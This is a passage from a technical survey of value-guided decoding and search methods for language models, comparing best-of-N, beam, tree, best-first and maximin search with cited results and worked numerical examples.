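Restarting from the prompt is simpler. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to abandon an unsafe draft and write a new answer with the draft still in its context. The new answers are almost always safe, but the method requires training the language model itself. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that restarting is wasteful when only one phrase in a long text is at fault.

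#### Discarding the answer

Discarding suits systems that sample many answers. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) describes speculative rejection, which stops low-scoring drafts early and never resumes them. This takes less computation than completing every draft for best-of-N, but a draft discarded by mistake cannot recover. Nath and colleagues' cut-off of zero had the same drawback.

When the model generates only one answer per problem, a false alarm leaves that problem unanswered. On the MATH dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues' method used 84% of the original tokens, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%.

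#### Passing the problem on

A system can also hand the problem to a person or a stronger model. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) stops generation when the value falls below the worth of this fallback minus its cost. If the fallback were worth 0.3 in the running example, the system would stop after step A and continue after B or C. This would raise the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.42.

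This rule can stop too soon. Suppose stopping yields 0.3, and the next step has a 30% chance of raising the current value from 0.27 to 0.9 and otherwise lowers it to 0. The rule stops because 0.27 is less than 0.3. Waiting one more step before deciding would yield 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48 on average. Stopping now is better only if the penalty for the extra tokens exceeds the gain of 0.18.

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on OlympiadBench with a Qwen2.5 math model that normally solved 43% of the problems. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 91% of the rest were correct, compared with 75% for the best baseline. Out of 100 problems, the model would answer 10 and get about 9 right. The fallback would receive the other 90, including about 34 that the model would have solved.

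## Choosing among candidate steps and blocks

Besides going back after a low score, a decoder can sample several continuations, score them all, and keep the best. This needs no score cut-off, because the decoder only compares the candidates with one another. Methods differ in the length of each candidate and the number of unfinished texts they keep, and both choices affect how accurate the scores must be.

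### The best of K next steps

The simplest procedure keeps one prefix:

1. Sample K possible next steps from the base model.
2. Append each one to the prefix and score the result.
3. Keep the highest-scoring step and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the kept step ends the answer.

All K candidates share a prefix, so the scores only have to rank them. A value model that rates every continuation of a hard problem 0.3 too low leads to the same choice as an accurate one.

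A decoder can't select a step that the base model didn't sample, even if its scores are exact. In the running example, the best step, C, has a base probability of 0.1, so it appears among six samples 47% of the time. If the base model finishes the text after the selected step, the chance of success is 36% without selection, 67% with the best of six samples, and 87% with the best of 24.

### A beam of prefixes

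The procedure above loses a good solution for ever if one score is wrong. Beam search keeps B prefixes instead:

1. Sample K next steps from each of the B prefixes.
2. Score all B × K longer prefixes together and keep the best B.
3. Set finished answers aside and continue with the rest.
4. Choose among the finished answers by score or by vote.

In beam search, the scores have to be comparable across different partial solutions to the same problem. If the value model overrates one partial solution, its continuations can fill the whole beam. Running several small searches independently reduces this risk, because each keeps its own best partial solutions.

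### Comparing costs fairly

A beam search that keeps four prefixes and samples six candidates for each takes more computation than best-of-8. Suppose every solution has ten steps of 30 tokens, and the scorer is as large as the base model, so processing a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating one. Each round of the beam search generates 24 steps, or 720 tokens. If the scorer stores its calculations for the prefix, it processes only the new step for each candidate. Otherwise, it has to process the whole prefix again each time.

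| Method | Tokens written | Scorer passes | Tokens read, prefix stored | Tokens read, prefix reread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 2,400 | 8 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Beam of 4, 6 candidates each | 7,200 | 240 | 7,200 | 39,600 |
| Best-of-24 | 7,200 | 24 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Majority vote of 48 | 14,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The beam takes three times as much computation as best-of-8, so a fair comparison is with best-of-24 or a plain vote among 48 answers. If the scorer reprocesses the prefix each time, the beam takes as much computation as best-of-78 or a vote among 156. The beam also has to stop ten times for scoring, whereas best-of-N can generate all its answers without interruption.

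Token counts alone would not measure those pauses. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting resources separately when they have no common unit, and object to treating different search methods as interchangeable under a single "budget". *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) at least equalises the number of candidates, fixing the total per round at N and varying how many prefixes survive. With N = 8, the search keeps eight, four or two prefixes and samples one, two or four continuations from each, respectively. Keeping all eight is best-of-8, because no selection happens until the end.

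### From one token to the whole answer

A step is a natural unit when a solution has one line per step, but long reasoning often has no clear steps. A decoder can instead divide the text into blocks of a fixed number of tokens. It then chooses at every token if blocks are one token long, or only once, at the end, if a single block covers the whole answer, which is best-of-N.

Shorter blocks give a scorer more chances to correct the text, but also more chances to introduce errors. Suppose, as an idealised example, that an answer has ten blocks, each is right with probability 0.8 independently of the others, and one wrong block makes the whole answer wrong. A single answer succeeds 11% of the time. Best-of-8 with a perfect scorer succeeds 60% of the time, because all ten blocks have to be right in the same answer. Using that scorer to choose the best of eight candidates at every block generates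 the same number of tokens and almost always succeeds, because each block can come from a different sample. But if the scorer picks a wrong block 5% of the time, the chance of ten correct choices is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

#### Controlled Decoding's blocks

Mudgal and colleagues tested the block version of Controlled Decoding, which samples K blocks of M tokens and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. When the reward was the length of the reply, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-50, at a similar divergence from the base model. This is plausible because one choice among K samples changes the base model's distribution by a KL divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.96 for six samples and 2.93 for fifty. Three successive choices among six can therefore diverge from the base model about as much as one choice among fifty.

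Length is an easy case, though. On summaries, block selection beat IPO but did not match best-of-N, which it also failed to match on helpfulness and harmlessness. On the helpfulness task, where the longest blocks tested were 32 tokens, shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off. On length, block selection did much worse with a value model trained on copied outcomes than with one trained by temporal differences. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that the first model's noisier predictions were the cause.

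Even when choosing block by block scores no better than best-of-N, it lets a chatbot show the first block while writing the second. With best-of-N, the chatbot can't show anything until all the candidate answers are complete. The scorer also worked with PaLM 2 models larger than the one it was trained for, about as well as best-of-N did.

#### Scoring less often

Many intermediate scores add little information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score's range. Their search therefore scores candidates only once every g steps. After each selection, it extends the surviving prefixes by g − 1 steps without branching, then samples several candidates for one more step.

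In the ten-step example, scoring every second step cuts the number of tokens the beam generates from 7,200 to 4,200 and the number of scorer passes from 240 to 120. However, the beam then has no alternative candidates for the steps between selections.

The best interval between scores depended on the base model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, scoring every third step reached about 88% accuracy, while scoring every step took roughly four times the computation to reach 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special math training, did best on the same test when scored at every step. A capable model can write several sound steps in a row, so frequent checks mostly waste computation, but a weaker model goes wrong sooner and benefits from them. With small compute budgets, frequent scoring was usually the safer choice for all the models.

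Chen and colleagues then chose the interval to suit the budget and the task's difficulty. At best, this gained 3.1% over beam search and 3.6% over best-of-N, with over 52% less computation. These results depend on first tuning the interval on similar problems. A year later, *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reported that there was still no rigorous theory of when each interval is best.

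### Value-Guided Search

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of block selection on reasoning models. The base models were smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. These models write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, with many line breaks that don't mark separate steps.

The value model has 1.5 billion parameters and gives a score at every token. To train it, the researchers took solutions written by four DeepSeek models, cut them off at random points, and had the smallest of the four, also with 1.5 billion parameters, finish them. This produced 2.5 million reasoning traces on 45,000 problems. The value model learned to predict whether each trace would end correctly, end incorrectly, or fail to finish within the limit. Its score is the predicted chance of a correct ending when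 the smallest model writes the rest.

The search samples two blocks of 4,096 tokens from each surviving prefix and keeps half of all the blocks. An answer can have at most four blocks, so the search makes only a few choices per answer. For larger budgets, it splits into several independent searches.

#### The weighted vote at the end

A weighted vote then selects the final answer, with each finished solution weighted by its final value. Suppose three solutions give 12 with a value of 0.2 each, two give 15 with 0.5 each, and one gives 20 with 0.8. A plain vote returns 12, and best-of-N returns 20. The weighted vote returns 15, because the values for 15 add up to 1.0, compared with 0.6 for 12 and 0.8 for 20. Weighted voting can therefore avoid both a mistake that many solutions share and a single solution whose value is too high.

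The main test used 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT. The table gives average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model with 256 generations per problem.

| Scorer | Weighted vote, no search | Search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| New value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on pairs of complete answers, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
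| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A plain majority vote scored 39.7%, and the value model scored six points higher. Weighting the votes added 3.5 of those points, and the search added 2.5. A gain of 2.5 points is only three of the 120 problems, and the reported uncertainties are 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the benefit of searching is much less certain than the benefit of having a scorer.

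Wang and colleagues also tested the search more directly by running it with randomly chosen blocks while keeping the weighted vote at the end. Choosing blocks by value gave higher accuracy at every budget they tried. But the search brought no such benefit when it returned the single highest-scoring answer, so the vote is essential to the method.

They tuned several settings on AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test sets. This probably didn't inflate the result, because the method gained only 1 point over a plain vote on that set and 7 to 8.5 points on each of the other three. The preprint's abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% as 64 generations, but the results table gives 256, and the published abstract omits the figure.

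#### What the value model rejects

In one problem, a toddler moves the first digit of √(abcd) in front of the root, making a√(bcd), and the value stays the same. One candidate block instead placed the digit at the end of the number under the root, an error that makes the rest of the work useless. The value model scored this block 0.337 and a competing block with the correct reading 0.999. A detector with a cut-off of 0.3 would have missed the error, but the search avoided it because a better block was available.

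#### The saving over majority voting

Search needed substantially fewer generations than a plain vote to reach the same accuracy. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens instead of 12,793. Up to half of the base model's answers hit the length limit, often before reaching a result. The value model learned to treat such endings as failures, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding repetitive text.

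The saving in computation is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues underestimate the scorer's share, which they put far below 1%. They count each score as if the value model processed a single token, but it has to read the whole block. When the base model and the value model each have 1.5 billion parameters, scoring roughly doubles the computation. After allowing for the shorter answers, a search with 256 generations uses as much computation as a plain vote among roughly 450. The same scorer adds proportionally less to a larger base model, only about 11% for one with 14 billion parameters.

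#### Guiding larger models

The value model also helped larger DeepSeek models, although it was trained on a smaller one's completions. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 128 generations, search scored 56.4% and a plain vote 50.5%. For the 14-billion-parameter model with 64 generations, search scored 61.0% and the vote 59.6%, but on AIME 2025 search scored only 59.6% and the vote 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the largest model's reasoning no longer resembled the value model's training data, and they recommend training a new value model for stronger generators.

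The 61.0% is about the same as the 60.8% that the full DeepSeek-R1 got with a single answer. But by Wang and colleagues' estimates, 64 generations from the smaller model take about 24 times as much computation as one from R1. Such a search makes sense when the larger model won't fit on the available hardware, but much less so as a way to save computation.

*KARL* (2026) adapts the method to agents that search for information, with a 4-billion-parameter value model.

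### Scoring chunks with a larger model

A developer without a value model can use a stronger language model as the scorer. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, had a small model sample k chunks of equal length, and a larger model compute how probable it found each one. The larger model writes nothing and needs no extra training. They tried two scores:

- the larger model's average log-probability per token
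- the same average minus the small model's average

Suppose the larger model gives one chunk an average of −0.4 and another −0.5, while the small model gives them −0.3 and −0.9. The first chunk has the higher plain score, which uses only the larger model's average. The contrastive score subtracts the small model's average from the larger model's, giving −0.1 for the first chunk and +0.4 for the second, so the second chunk ranks higher.

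Neither score is a Q-value, because neither is calculated from a reward. The contrastive score has the same form as the DPO log-ratio, with the larger model in place of the preference-trained one. It favours text that the larger, stronger model would produce, which is useful only to the extent that this model tends to be right.

The chunks need equal lengths because the larger model gave longer steps higher average probabilities per token. With natural steps, the search would therefore tend to choose longer steps even when shorter ones were better.

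The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the writer, Qwen2.5-32B as the scorer, 32 candidates and chunks of 20 tokens. Minerva Math is a set of 272 harder questions.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.7% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| Best-of-32 by the larger model's probability | 80.7% | 52.6% | 21.3% |
| Steps chosen by a 72B process reward model | 92.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% |
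| Chunks chosen by the contrastive score | 92.5% | 68.8% | 39.0% |
| 32B model writes one greedy answer | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% |

The larger model's probabilities worked well for choosing among chunks but poorly for choosing among finished answers. On MATH, the accuracy of best-of-N selection by probability fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of answers grew from 8 to 32. With the contrastive score, chunks of 10 or 20 tokens worked well on all the datasets, and chunks of 50 also worked on MATH. Accuracy fell sharply when one chunk covered the whole answer.

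Choosing among candidates during generation can also produce correct solutions that independent sampling would have missed. With a Llama model and eight candidates, the method solved 71.3% of GSM8K problems. Choosing among eight independently sampled answers could have solved at most 70.5%, the share of problems for which at least one of those answers was correct.

The main objection to the search, shown in the last row of the table, is that the larger model does better by answering alone. It also uses less computation that way, because the search makes it read 32 candidate tokens for each one kept in the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B and a 72-billion-parameter scorer, the search averaged 63.7% over five test sets with 16 candidates, and the scorer alone got 64.1%. The search may be faster, though, because the larger model scores a whole chunk in one pass. A typical GSM8K answer needs about nine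 rounds of scoring, whereas the larger model would need more than 160 successive passes to write the answer itself.

The best block length therefore ranges from 10 or 20 tokens here to 4,096 in Value-Guided Search. Answer length explains part of the difference, since GSM8K solutions have fewer than 200 tokens and the DeepSeek models write more than 10,000. The methods also use different kinds of scores. A larger model's probabilities score the wording token by token, so their average over a long text can hide one fatal mistake. A value model's forecast may hardly change over 20 tokens of a long solution, so its errors can exceed the real differences between short blocks.

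### Tree search with a leftover critic

Beam search never returns to a prefix that it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the alternatives in a tree and decides again and again which one to examine next. Liu and colleagues used it to get more from the critic that PPO trains, which developers usually throw away. Before choosing each token, their method, PPO-MCTS, runs a number of simulations with four stages:

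1. Select: start at the current prefix and follow the most attractive tokens until reaching one that the search hasn't examined.
2. Expand: add the most probable next tokens to the tree as new branches.
3. Evaluate: score the new prefix with the critic, or with the actual reward if the text has ended.
4. Back up: update the average value and the number of visits for every prefix on the path.

After the last simulation, the decoder favours the token with the most visits. The attractiveness of a token is

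Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N(s) counts the visits to the prefix, N(s, a) counts the visits to the token, and c sets how much to explore. The second term is large for tokens that the language model finds probable and the search has rarely tried.

In the running example with c = 1, PPO-MCTS is slow to try an improbable option. It gives untried options the value of their prefix, here 0.36. The search tries A first because A has the highest probability, and then alternates between A and B. If deeper visits leave their averages at 0.2 and 0.5, the search first tries C in the ninth simulation and finds its value of 0.9. Scoring all three options directly would have found C with three calls. Tree search is worth the extra computation when a first score is unreliable and looking further ahead can correct it.

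The search also needs Q-values on a suitable scale. Adding 1 to every Q-value at a prefix doesn't change which option is chosen, but multiplying them all by ten makes the exploration term almost irrelevant. Liu and colleagues had this problem because their critic's values could be in the tens. When untried options started at zero, the search tended to reduce to greedy decoding.

The method ran 50 simulations per token in tests on steering a text's sentiment and reducing toxicity. The best-of-n baseline chose among 50 complete texts for sentiment and 20 for toxicity.

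| Measure | PPO model alone | Best-of-n | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text, when wanted | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Negative text, when wanted | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
| Highest toxicity among 25 samples, on average | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |

For positive text, human judges also preferred the sentiment of the searched version, choosing it in 49% of comparisons and the plain version in 27%. But they found the plain version more on topic, by 44% to 37%.

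The comparison with best-of-n is less convincing. If half of all samples are positive, selecting from 50 with a good scorer should succeed far more than half the time. This baseline selected texts by the critic's score, which apparently didn't identify positive texts once they were complete. The tree search had better information because it used the actual reward whenever it reached the end of a text. A fairer baseline would have ranked the 50 texts by that reward.

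For a helpful and harmless chatbot, the search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75. When the search used the original reward model instead of the critic, the average reward fell slightly, to 1.70. A simpler method without a tree sampled each token according to the critic's scores for the most probable candidates, and its average reward was 0.89. That method ignored the candidates' relative probabilities, so its low reward doesn't prove that the tree is necessary.

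With 50 simulations and no reuse of parts of the tree, PPO-MCTS takes about 100 times as long as ordinary decoding. Searching over chunks keeps the tree much shallower. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) searches this way to produce training solutions, using four candidates, eight simulations and ten searched chunks.

### Best-first search with a Q-value

Best-first search has no rounds. It keeps every unfinished prefix it has made and always extends the most promising one, however short. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**, a different work from the similarly named *Q♯*, rate each prefix by

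f(s) = g(s) + λ × max Q(s, a).

Here g(s) measures the quality of the steps so far, and the largest Q-value among six sampled next steps estimates what the rest can achieve. The search runs as follows:

1. Start a list that contains only the prompt.
2. Take the prefix with the highest f from the list.
3. If it is a finished answer, return it.
4. Otherwise, sample six next steps, add the six longer prefixes to the list, and go back to stage 2.

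Suppose g is zero and two candidate first steps score 0.7 and 0.6. The search extends the 0.7 step, but its continuations score only 0.5 and 0.3. The highest score on the list is now 0.6, so the search goes back and extends that step. A method that keeps only one prefix would have extended the continuation that scored 0.5.

The scores must therefore be comparable between prefixes of different lengths. If they tend to fall as a solution gets longer, the search keeps returning to the beginning, and if they tend to rise, it rarely goes back. The formula comes from A\*, a method for finding shortest paths. A\* is certain to find the best path if its estimate never makes the remainder look worse than it is, but learned Q-values don't guarantee this. The training labels in *Q\** at least tend to be optimistic, because each step gets the value of the best rollout found after it, so one successful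 rollout is enough for a label of 1.

The table compares the method with best-of-N, using the same Q-value model for both. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks. For these tasks, g also penalised code with unmatched brackets or faulty indentation.

| Base model and test | Base model alone | Best-of-N | Q\* search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 65.2% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 41.9% | 46.8% | 49.1% |
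| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 50.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, MBPP | 74.6% | 75.0% | 77.0% |

Using a process reward model for g raised the GSM8K result to 80.8%. The gain over best-of-N on MBPP is ten tasks out of 500, which could be due to chance.

The larger problem is the compute budget. The search produced six complete solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest f. Each time it extended a prefix, it sampled six steps and kept the unused ones for later. If best-of-N also used six solutions, the search generated at least six times as many steps, even if it never went back to an earlier prefix. A comparison at equal computation would need best-of-36 or more, and the reported results don't include one.

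## When guidance makes answers worse, and what helps

Guidance can make answers worse even when the value model tests as accurate. The model's scores may be unreliable early in the text, and choosing the highest score favours candidates the model overrates. Small errors can also add up during decoding, or guidance can lead to text unlike the training data. Even accurate scores mislead if the reward is wrong. Each of these problems has different signs and needs a different remedy.

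### Weak scores early in the text

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared tree search with best-of-N on 23 mathematics benchmarks and counted the tokens each method generated. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the same family scored them.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written (millions) |
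|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8 by the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| One prefix, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 |
| One prefix, best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam of 4, 6 candidates each | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

The beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8 and scored 0.8 points lower. The score difference could be due to chance, so the study shows that beam search didn't help but not that it did harm. Both methods that kept a single prefix scored significantly lower than best-of-8.

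Monte Carlo tree search has a low average because of one benchmark, MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which it got 31.7% right and best-of-8 got 74.0%. Over the other 22 benchmarks it averaged 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8, but it still needed 11 times as many tokens. This version completes a solution from each new prefix and scores only the finished text, without using intermediate scores.

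Best-first search reached a final answer on only 53% of problems, perhaps because the scores tended to fall as solutions grew.

Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between a prefix's score and the correctness of the final answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Correlations were higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the reward model's training problems, than on the other benchmarks. About 30 steps before the end, they were similarly low for both groups of benchmarks.

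Some of this decline is unavoidable. In the running example, even exact Q-values for the first step have only a 0.47 correlation with success. The correlation of 0.5 near the end is more worrying, since a perfect scorer would reach 1 on a finished answer. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so a better scorer could have raised best-of-8 accuracy by about 7 points.

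The study also gives a prefix a value of 1 if *some* continuation reaches the right answer through valid steps, and 0 otherwise, rather than using the base model's chance of success. A value model trained on the base model's outcomes might guide a search better. The experiments cover only one pair of models. Value-Guided Search did gain from searching when it made just a few choices per answer.

#### Looking harder for a high score

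Cinquin and colleagues also tried to find higher-scoring steps by changing how many candidates the search samples. If m is the best score so far and f is the unknown score of the next candidate, their method samples again when

E[max(0, f − m)] > c,

where c is the cost of another sample. Suppose the best score is 0.8 and the next candidate is equally likely to score 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95. The expected improvement is 0.15/3 = 0.05, so the search continues if c is 0.03 and stops if c is 0.06. The real distribution of scores is unknown, so the method estimates it from the candidates already sampled.

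This rule gave 70.5% with a fixed cost and 71.4% with a cost that rose during the search, both significantly below best-of-8. Sampling 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help either. If the base model can write correct solutions but a more thorough search for high scores doesn't find them, the scores are probably the problem.

The practical remedy is to make fewer decisions early in the text by using longer blocks, keeping more prefixes, or waiting for complete answers. Before choosing one of these, a developer can run rollouts from early prefixes to check whether the value model is weak or the outcome is still undecided at that point.

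### How choosing the maximum favours lucky errors

Suppose several candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero. The largest of eight errors averages 1.42 standard deviations, and the largest of 100 averages 2.51. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the highest score is on average about 0.14 too high with eight candidates and 0.25 too high with 100.

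This does no harm when the candidates are equally good. But suppose one candidate has a true value of 0.6 and all the others have 0.4, with the same errors. The better candidate is chosen 71% of the time when there are seven others, but only 32% of the time when there are 99.

Sampling more candidates usually adds more good ones. If every candidate has the same chance of being good and all scoring errors follow the same normal distribution, accuracy keeps rising with the number of candidates, because a very high score is stronger evidence of quality than a moderately high one. A fall in accuracy therefore suggests something worse than ordinary noise, such as a type of wrong answer that the scorer consistently overrates.

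In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how this affects a search that keeps one prefix. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer. The search makes a fatal choice if every viable candidate's error stays below some level and at least one non-viable candidate's error is large enough to overtake them. A weak base model makes this more likely because it produces fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones.

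The risk accumulates over a solution because a search that never backtracks can't recover from a fatal choice. Joo and Klabjan assume that the scores become less noisy as the solution grows, so long solutions are riskier because they involve more choices, not because the scores get worse. A beam of four is safer because it drops every viable candidate only if four non-viable ones outscore them all.

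#### Maximin search

Their remedy, maximin search, assumes that the scorer makes similar errors on similar texts. A beam full of near-copies could then fail all at once. The method chooses which m prefixes to keep by maximising

(sum of their scores) − B × √(sum of K over all pairs).

K is a similarity between 0 and 1, computed from the reward model's hidden states. The sum includes each prefix paired with itself, for which K = 1, and counts every other pair twice. B sets how large the shared errors might be.

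Suppose the search must keep two of three prefixes. The first two score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.9. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. With B = 0.3, the results are:

- first and second: 1.78 − 0.3 × √3.8 = 1.20
- first and third: 1.70 − 0.3 × √2.2 = 1.26

Ordinary beam search would keep the first two, but maximin search keeps the first and third. If B correctly limits how much the errors can vary with the text, the penalty equals the largest total error the chosen set could have. The method therefore maximises the minimum possible true total, hence its name.

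B is unknown in practice, so the method estimates it from how much the step scores vary within each solution. That estimate doesn't guarantee the limit. The penalty also has no effect when the search keeps a single prefix, because every candidate then gets the same penalty.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model. Each search kept a quarter of its N prefixes at a time and sampled four continuations of each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

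| Base model and test | N | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 64 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 16 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 64 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
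| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin search beat ordinary beam search in seven of these eight comparisons and added less than 1% to the running time. That makes it an attractive change for a system that already uses beam search. But the gains are small, and each MATH-500 figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

The abstract reports an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary guided search, but the paper's results show relative gains of about 3% to 28%, depending on the model and N. Most of the improvement comes from the AIME competitions. On one of them, accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is little more than one extra problem out of 30.

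In another test, the researchers added random noise to the scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy, relative to its original value, by 12.7% for beam search and 1.4% for maximin search. Even with a standard deviation of 3, which should be larger than most real differences between scores, beam search lost only 16.9%. Much of its accuracy apparently didn't depend on the intermediate scores.

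#### Over-optimism without a value model

Beam search can have a similar problem when it uses only the language model's probabilities. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with a token-level beam of five.

| Base model | Test | Greedy | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-1.5B | GSM8K | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | MATH-500 | 23.6% | 25.6% |
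| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 85.3% | 58.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 8.8% |

The explanation treats the model's logits as Q-values. The log-probabilities of the tokens in a partial text then add up to the last token's Q-value minus the prompt's value. All the candidates share a prompt, so beam search ranks them by the Q-value of their last token. It therefore favours texts whose Q-values are too high because the model saw few similar examples in training.

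Answer length may also explain such a collapse. Each extra token lowers a text's total probability, so a search that doesn't correct for length can favour answers that stop too soon. When beam search performs far worse than greedy decoding, comparing the lengths of their answers is a good first check.

The proposed remedy adds a fine-tuning loss that raises the logits of tokens in correct example solutions. It raises them most for tokens the model already considers likely, so much of its effect may come from making the model more confident.

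After fine-tuning on about 10,000 solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% on MATH-500 with beam search. The added loss raised this to 60.4%. Greedy decoding after ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer baseline, and it scored 56.0%, so most of the 19-point gain only made up for accuracy lost to beam search. On GSM8K, beam search with the added loss scored 87.9%, almost the same as greedy decoding at 87.3%.

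### Small errors over a long text

Token-level guidance can turn small errors into large ones, even though it samples from the new probabilities instead of taking the maximum. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. An answer succeeds if it contains no c, so exact guidance would write a and b equally often.

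Suppose the value model overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The ratio rule then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice in a short text, but as the text gets longer, the expected surplus of a's grows faster than the random variation in their number. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19 for a text of 100 letters and 0.77 for one of 2,500.

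In this example, the guided model writes some successful answers too often and others too rarely. An accuracy test would miss this problem because every answer still succeeds. The problem matters if the answers should stay varied or keep the base model's style.

In the paper's second example, each score is correct but arrives one token late. All candidates for the next token get the same score, because it reflects only the text before them, so guidance has no effect. The next score shows whether the chosen token was good, and a decoder that can erase text could still use that score.

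#### A decoder that sometimes erases

The paper's method, called VGB, moves back and forth through the text at random. At each prefix s, it chooses between two kinds of move, with these weights:

- erase the last token or step: V(s)
- add a: π(a | s) × V(s followed by a)

If the reward is right-or-wrong and the values are exact, the weights for adding text sum to V(s). In the running example, the weights are 0.12 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.09 for C. They sum to 0.36, which is also the weight for erasing, so the decoder erases half the time. But if the value model gave the prefix 0.36 and the weights for all the next steps summed to only 0.10, the decoder would erase with probability 0.36/0.46, or 78%. Low scores for the next steps therefore make the decoder more likely to erase the previous step.

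Errors in the intermediate scores cancel in the long run. The decoder moves between a shorter text and a longer one equally often in both directions, at a rate that depends on the longer text's base probability multiplied by its score. Each complete answer can be reached from only one shorter text. If the decoder uses the true reward to score complete answers, how often it reaches each one therefore depends only on that answer's base probability and true reward, regardless of the value model's earlier predictions.

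The guarantee assumes that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For a text of H tokens or steps, the decoder then needs about

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

moves to come close to the correct distribution, leaving out constants and logarithms. Scores that are up to twice too high or too low would multiply the number of moves by 16. The decoder may also stop at an unfinished text and have to start again, which brings the total to about H³ moves, although a modified version reduces this to H².

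Ten blocks would therefore take on the order of 100 moves, and 1,000 single tokens would take on the order of a million, before multiplying by the factor for errors. The method makes most sense for short texts or long blocks. Without a true check at the end, errors in the final scores remain, but the paper proves a weaker guarantee that prevents them from growing out of control as the text gets longer.

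#### Results with erasing

The experiments mostly used small tasks in which the researchers could compare the answers with the correct distribution. In the three-letter task, with a trained value model, VGB stayed closer to that distribution than token-level guidance did, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. In another task, where the value was easy to learn at some positions and very hard at others, VGB also found successful answers in less time.

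Both methods used Qwen2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and on the number of distinct tests. In a third task, the model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini usually rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

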